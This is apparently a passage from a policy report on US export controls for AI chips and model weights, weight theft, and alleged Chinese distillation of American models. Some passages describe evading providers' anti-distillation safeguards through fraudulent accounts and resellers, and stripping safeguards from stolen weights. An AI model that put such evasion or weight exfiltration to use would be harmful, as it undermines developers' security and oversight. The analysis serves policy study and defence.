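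### Whether AI chip buyers are in the same position

Like the large banks, Alibaba and Tencent have a lot of foreign business to lose, so a credible threat to that business should influence them even without a prosecution. Moonshot's reported withdrawal from its Indonesian contract shows that start-ups can react quickly too, though the operator also needed a licence.

In 2018 the United States could threaten to cut off ZTE's supply of American parts, but it can't make that threat to a university that has already been on the Entity List for 25 years. Small Chinese data-centre operators, like the regional banks, do little business abroad that Washington could threaten. If the large companies avoid smuggled chips, these operators can buy them and rent them out.

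The threat that worked on ZTE is also harder to use today. China has more chips of its own, and its export controls on rare earths got Washington to suspend the rule on affiliates. An attempt to cut off Alibaba completely would probably bring similar retaliation.

Washington could also put pressure on banks. Smugglers need to move large sums, such as the $50 million in transfers from China in the Texas case, and some owners of restricted hardware have borrowed against it. A bank with dollar business might refuse such customers if it risked losing access to the American financial system. The December 2023 order that threatens banks with this penalty covers Russia's military industry, not AI chips, so Washington would need other legal authority. Smugglers could also turn to small banks or to the public lender that financed a Blackwell server in Shanghai.

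### Whether fewer chips get through

The figures BIS publishes mostly measure its own activity. BIS says in its annual report that export controls had a positive effect on national security in 2025, but it does not estimate how many chips enforcement kept out of China. More indictments could mean that investigators are catching a larger share of smugglers or that more people are smuggling.

Known seizures are too small to have made smuggling unprofitable. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in Operation Gatekeeper. At $25,000 a chip, $50 million would buy 2,000 H100s, or 0.7 per cent of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. Even the less profitable of the two documented deals could have absorbed a loss of 14 per cent after handling costs. Unpublished seizures would raise the share, but total seizures would have to be about 20 times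 the Gatekeeper amount to reach 14 per cent. If enforcement has reduced smuggling, it has probably done so through fear of arrest or the loss of suppliers.

Grey-market prices rose in 2026, which could have been because enforcement drove smugglers out or because demand grew. Telling which requires an estimate of how many smuggled chips arrived that year, since the number should have fallen if smugglers left and risen if demand grew.

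Malaysia's permit rule could provide a better test because it started on a known date. If it worked, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records should have narrowed after July 2025. If smugglers only changed routes, a similar gap should have opened for Thailand or another neighbour. Epoch AI separates 2024 from 2025 in its estimates of smuggled chips but combines them in its published figures for the Malaysian trade gap, so those figures cannot show whether either change happened.

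## Model weights and copying through outputs

For almost two years the EAR contained a control on model weights, but the US government never enforced it, so there is no record of Chinese companies obeying or breaking it. American officials and AI companies instead accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires no access to weights, and the control did not cover it.

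### What classification 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the weights of the most powerful closed models under a new classification, 4E091. It applied to models whose training took at least 10^26 operations, including any later rounds of training. If each chip performs s operations per second and runs at a fraction u of full speed, n chips need

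time in seconds = 10^26 ÷ (n × s × u)

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. The 757 H100s that fit within the rental limit of November 2026 would take more than ten years.

Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 allied countries and denial for the rest. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. On that wording, a Chinese company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed an American licence to send its own weights home. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule*, BIS also published a warning sign for cloud companies in the United States: training an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary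 and then handing over the weights.

Openly published weights were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model above the threshold. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The control began at 10^26 operations or the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. A Chinese company that published a strong enough model could therefore have freed some closed American models from the control.

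The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send a model questions and receive answers. A Chinese developer could have collected millions of answers without obtaining anything classified under 4E091. If the developer trained a large closed model on those answers, the rule might have covered the new model, but only because of the computing power and chips used to train it.

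After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, according to Pillsbury. The National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091, the control on model weights, along with its extension to models trained abroad. Whether Chinese companies would comply with such a control is therefore hypothetical unless Washington imposes another one.

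### The rules that still apply to models

The licence terms for chips such as the H200 still restrict some weights. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, a recipient that rents out the chips may not transfer weights trained on them to users the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. A Chinese cloud company would breach its licence if it passed a customer's model to an undisclosed third company without that agreement. It is less clear how this condition applies if the customer publishes its weights, since anyone can then download them. There is no public evidence on whether recipients comply with the condition, and few H200s have reached the mainland.

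The November 2026 rule also affects models indirectly, through the supply of chips. Holland & Knight explains that a data centre's non-Chinese customer can count towards the limit on Chinese use if it trains, helps to train or provides models for a Chinese company. If a Thai start-up rented 2,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Shenzhen, and the data centre's chip supplier knew of the arrangement, the supplier would need a licence.

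"Providing" a model could mean handing over its weights or just selling access to it. If selling access counts, a supplier would have to ask whether a data centre's customers sell chatbot subscriptions in China. WilmerHale thinks the rule appears to expand BIS's authority by regulating computing services as well as goods, so a court might not accept this broader reading.

The weights of closed American models probably remain subject to the EAR's general rules on software and technology. If so, an exporter would still need a licence to send them to a Chinese company on the Entity List or to Chinese military intelligence.

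The main legal protection against the theft of model weights comes from laws other than export controls. US law punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, and breaking into a computer is a separate crime. China's criminal law also punishes the theft of trade secrets, but it allows dealers to sell smuggled chips. A company in Shenzhen that openly sold stolen weights would therefore run a legal risk that a chip dealer there does not, if the Chinese authorities were willing to act on a foreign company's complaint.

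OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and their terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. A user who breaks these terms may lose their account or be sued, but breaking them is not in itself an export offence.

### How weights differ from chips

Weights are much easier to move than chips. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, designed its planned GLM-5.5 model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights of a model that size fill 3 terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second can send them in 40 minutes:

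3 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 2,400 seconds

Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. Customs records, warehouse visits and location checks can't detect it because nothing has to be shipped. The best place to stop a thief is the owner's network. If a laboratory limited outgoing data to 10 million bits per second, the same transfer would take 28 days, giving its security staff much more time to notice.

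A single leak also does far more damage. If smugglers divert 2 per cent of a shipment of chips, the buyers get 2 per cent of its computing power. But suppose that 20 data centres store the same weights, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33 per cent

and one leak gives away the whole model. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for reviewing every application strictly. Meta had already seen how hard a leak is to reverse. In early 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the weights continued to circulate.

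Nvidia can refuse to repair a smuggled server or supply parts for it, but stolen weights keep working without help from their developer. They become outdated, though, so a thief who wanted to keep up would have to steal again when a better model came out.

Running stolen weights still requires chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 3-terabyte model would need at least 22 of them, which would fit in three eight-chip servers. Serving millions of users might take thousands more. Controls on chips therefore limit what a Chinese company could do with stolen weights, although three servers would be enough for a military laboratory to study a model or remove its safeguards.

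### Thefts of AI secrets

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. In 2022 Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Apple's self-driving car project before leaving for a Chinese carmaker.

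These convictions show that people with ties to Chinese companies have stolen AI technology, but neither man was convicted of stealing the weights of a leading model. Documents are much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of data. Prosecutors could reach both men because they worked in the United States, whereas a hacker working from China is unlikely to be convicted.

There is no publicly established case of a Chinese organisation stealing the weights of a leading closed American model. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target AI companies and that model weights are valuable to spies and extortionists, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. This is good reason to expect attempted thefts, but it does not show that Chinese developers were responsible for any or that any succeeded. A successful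 theft could also remain secret, because the victim might not know about it or might not want to tell its investors.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The new model learns some of the original's skills but has its own weights.

Chinese researchers have openly described training models on the outputs of US ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in a November 2024 paper that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers wrote in April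 2025 that they had used two OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries do it. The published papers are good evidence that Chinese institutions use American models for training, but weaker evidence of deception, since people trying to hide a serious breach would be unlikely to publish it.

### The accusations of 2026

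In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Moonshot held over 3.4 million of these through hundreds of accounts, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. That is at least 3,400 per account, about five times the average for the whole campaign, which suggests automated use.

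In July, Michael Kratsios made a more specific accusation against Moonshot. He said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods to avoid detection.

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three that Anthropic had already named. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly got around regional bans through "transfer stations", middlemen who resell access to American models.

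Some entries in the agencies' list of copied models are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their account cannot be right for the original R1. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it. These problems are a reason for caution about the advisory's details, though they do not discredit all of it.

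The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development of AI models, but it may supply only a tiny share of the training data. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. Long programming sessions could produce ten times as many tokens per exchange, which would bring the total to about 1 per cent of the size of V3's training data.

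A small amount of data can still matter a lot, because developers use carefully chosen answers late in training to teach a model to reason or write software. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets developers reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. A US official told Reuters that distillation on an industrial scale was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed. No published test has measured how much each factor contributed.

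Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from sanctions against those companies. The two firms also hold the best evidence, because only they can see which accounts sent which questions. Until outsiders can examine those records, the figures remain claims by interested parties, although the Chinese papers make the general accusation credible.

### China's answers and the lack of sanctions

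Most published responses have come from the Chinese government rather than the companies. In July, China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations lacked a factual or legal basis. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures against any sanctions. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, CNN reports.

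Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. The Straits Times reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments, but was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar distinction that month, writing that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft.

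Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said where ordinary use of a model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins. Some Chinese developers have asked their industry ministry to clarify this, which suggests that they would take instructions from Beijing seriously. Opening accounts under false names may be fraud, but it is doubtful that answers a company sells to its customers are trade secrets. Beijing's published policy encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it does not tell companies to copy American models.

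The US government has made threats over distillation but has imposed no known sanctions. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had listed no company for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in November, but cited the risk of chip diversion, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

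Technical defences may have had more effect. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of two unnamed people cited by The Business Times said this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that the new restrictions on rented chips could delay the model until 2027. This evidence is thin, and large models are often late for other reasons. If the account is accurate, a supplier's safeguards slowed a Chinese developer before any government had punished any Chinese developer for distillation.

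### Which incentives carry over from chips

The people who copy models do not face the same costs and risks as those who smuggle chips.

| | Chips | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | $25,000 or more for an H100 | Almost nothing | The price of a query |
| Likely middleman | Broker or shell company | Employee or hacker | Reseller of accounts |
| Supplier's hold after delivery | Repairs, parts and software | None | Can close accounts or alter answers |
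| Main legal barrier | Export controls | Trade secret and computer crime law | Terms of service |
| Strongest public evidence | Guilty pleas for smuggling | No established theft of a leading closed model | American laboratories' figures and Chinese research papers |

Distillation is more like the chip trade than weight theft is. Bans on direct supply create work for middlemen in both distillation and the chip trade, and these middlemen can open a new account or company when the old one is closed. A broker would struggle to keep selling stolen weights, because the first buyer could copy them and sell them for less. A thief is therefore more likely to work for one company or government than to supply a market with dozens of dealers.

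The risk of losing foreign business should deter large companies from stealing model weights, as it should deter them from smuggling chips. Alibaba, for example, relies on American courts to protect its foreign business. Global Times reports that in late October a US judge ruled in Alibaba's favour in a dispute over the Pentagon's list of companies said to support China's military. Proof that Alibaba had stolen a rival's model would endanger far more of its foreign business than proof that it had breached OpenAI's terms.

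A thief would also have trouble publishing a model built on stolen weights without being detected. Trained models keep traces of the random values they started from, so the victim could compare the published weights with its own. The victim could not make this comparison if a company used the stolen model only in private.

Beijing limits imports of H200 chips partly to protect Huawei's sales, but it has no comparable reason to keep out American model weights or outputs, which could help Chinese developers improve their own models. It could still restrain those developers to preserve its relations with Washington or to gain protection for Chinese companies' own secrets.

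### What Chinese open-weight models change

Chinese companies now publish strong models that anyone can download, run and modify. A university or hospital that can use one of these for free has little reason to seek stolen American weights, and the same is true of much military work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on Meta's openly published Llama model. This broke Meta's licence, which forbids military use.

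The motive to steal model weights is strongest where the best closed models are still ahead of Chinese ones, and it weakens as Chinese models improve on their own. A developer that had the weights could query the model as often as its chips allowed, without safeguards or the risk of losing an account. An intelligence service might want to study the model's weaknesses or use it in cyberattacks.

If American companies stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, the weights will become more valuable to anyone who still wants to copy those models. Laboratories that restrict access to their models therefore also need to protect the weights better.
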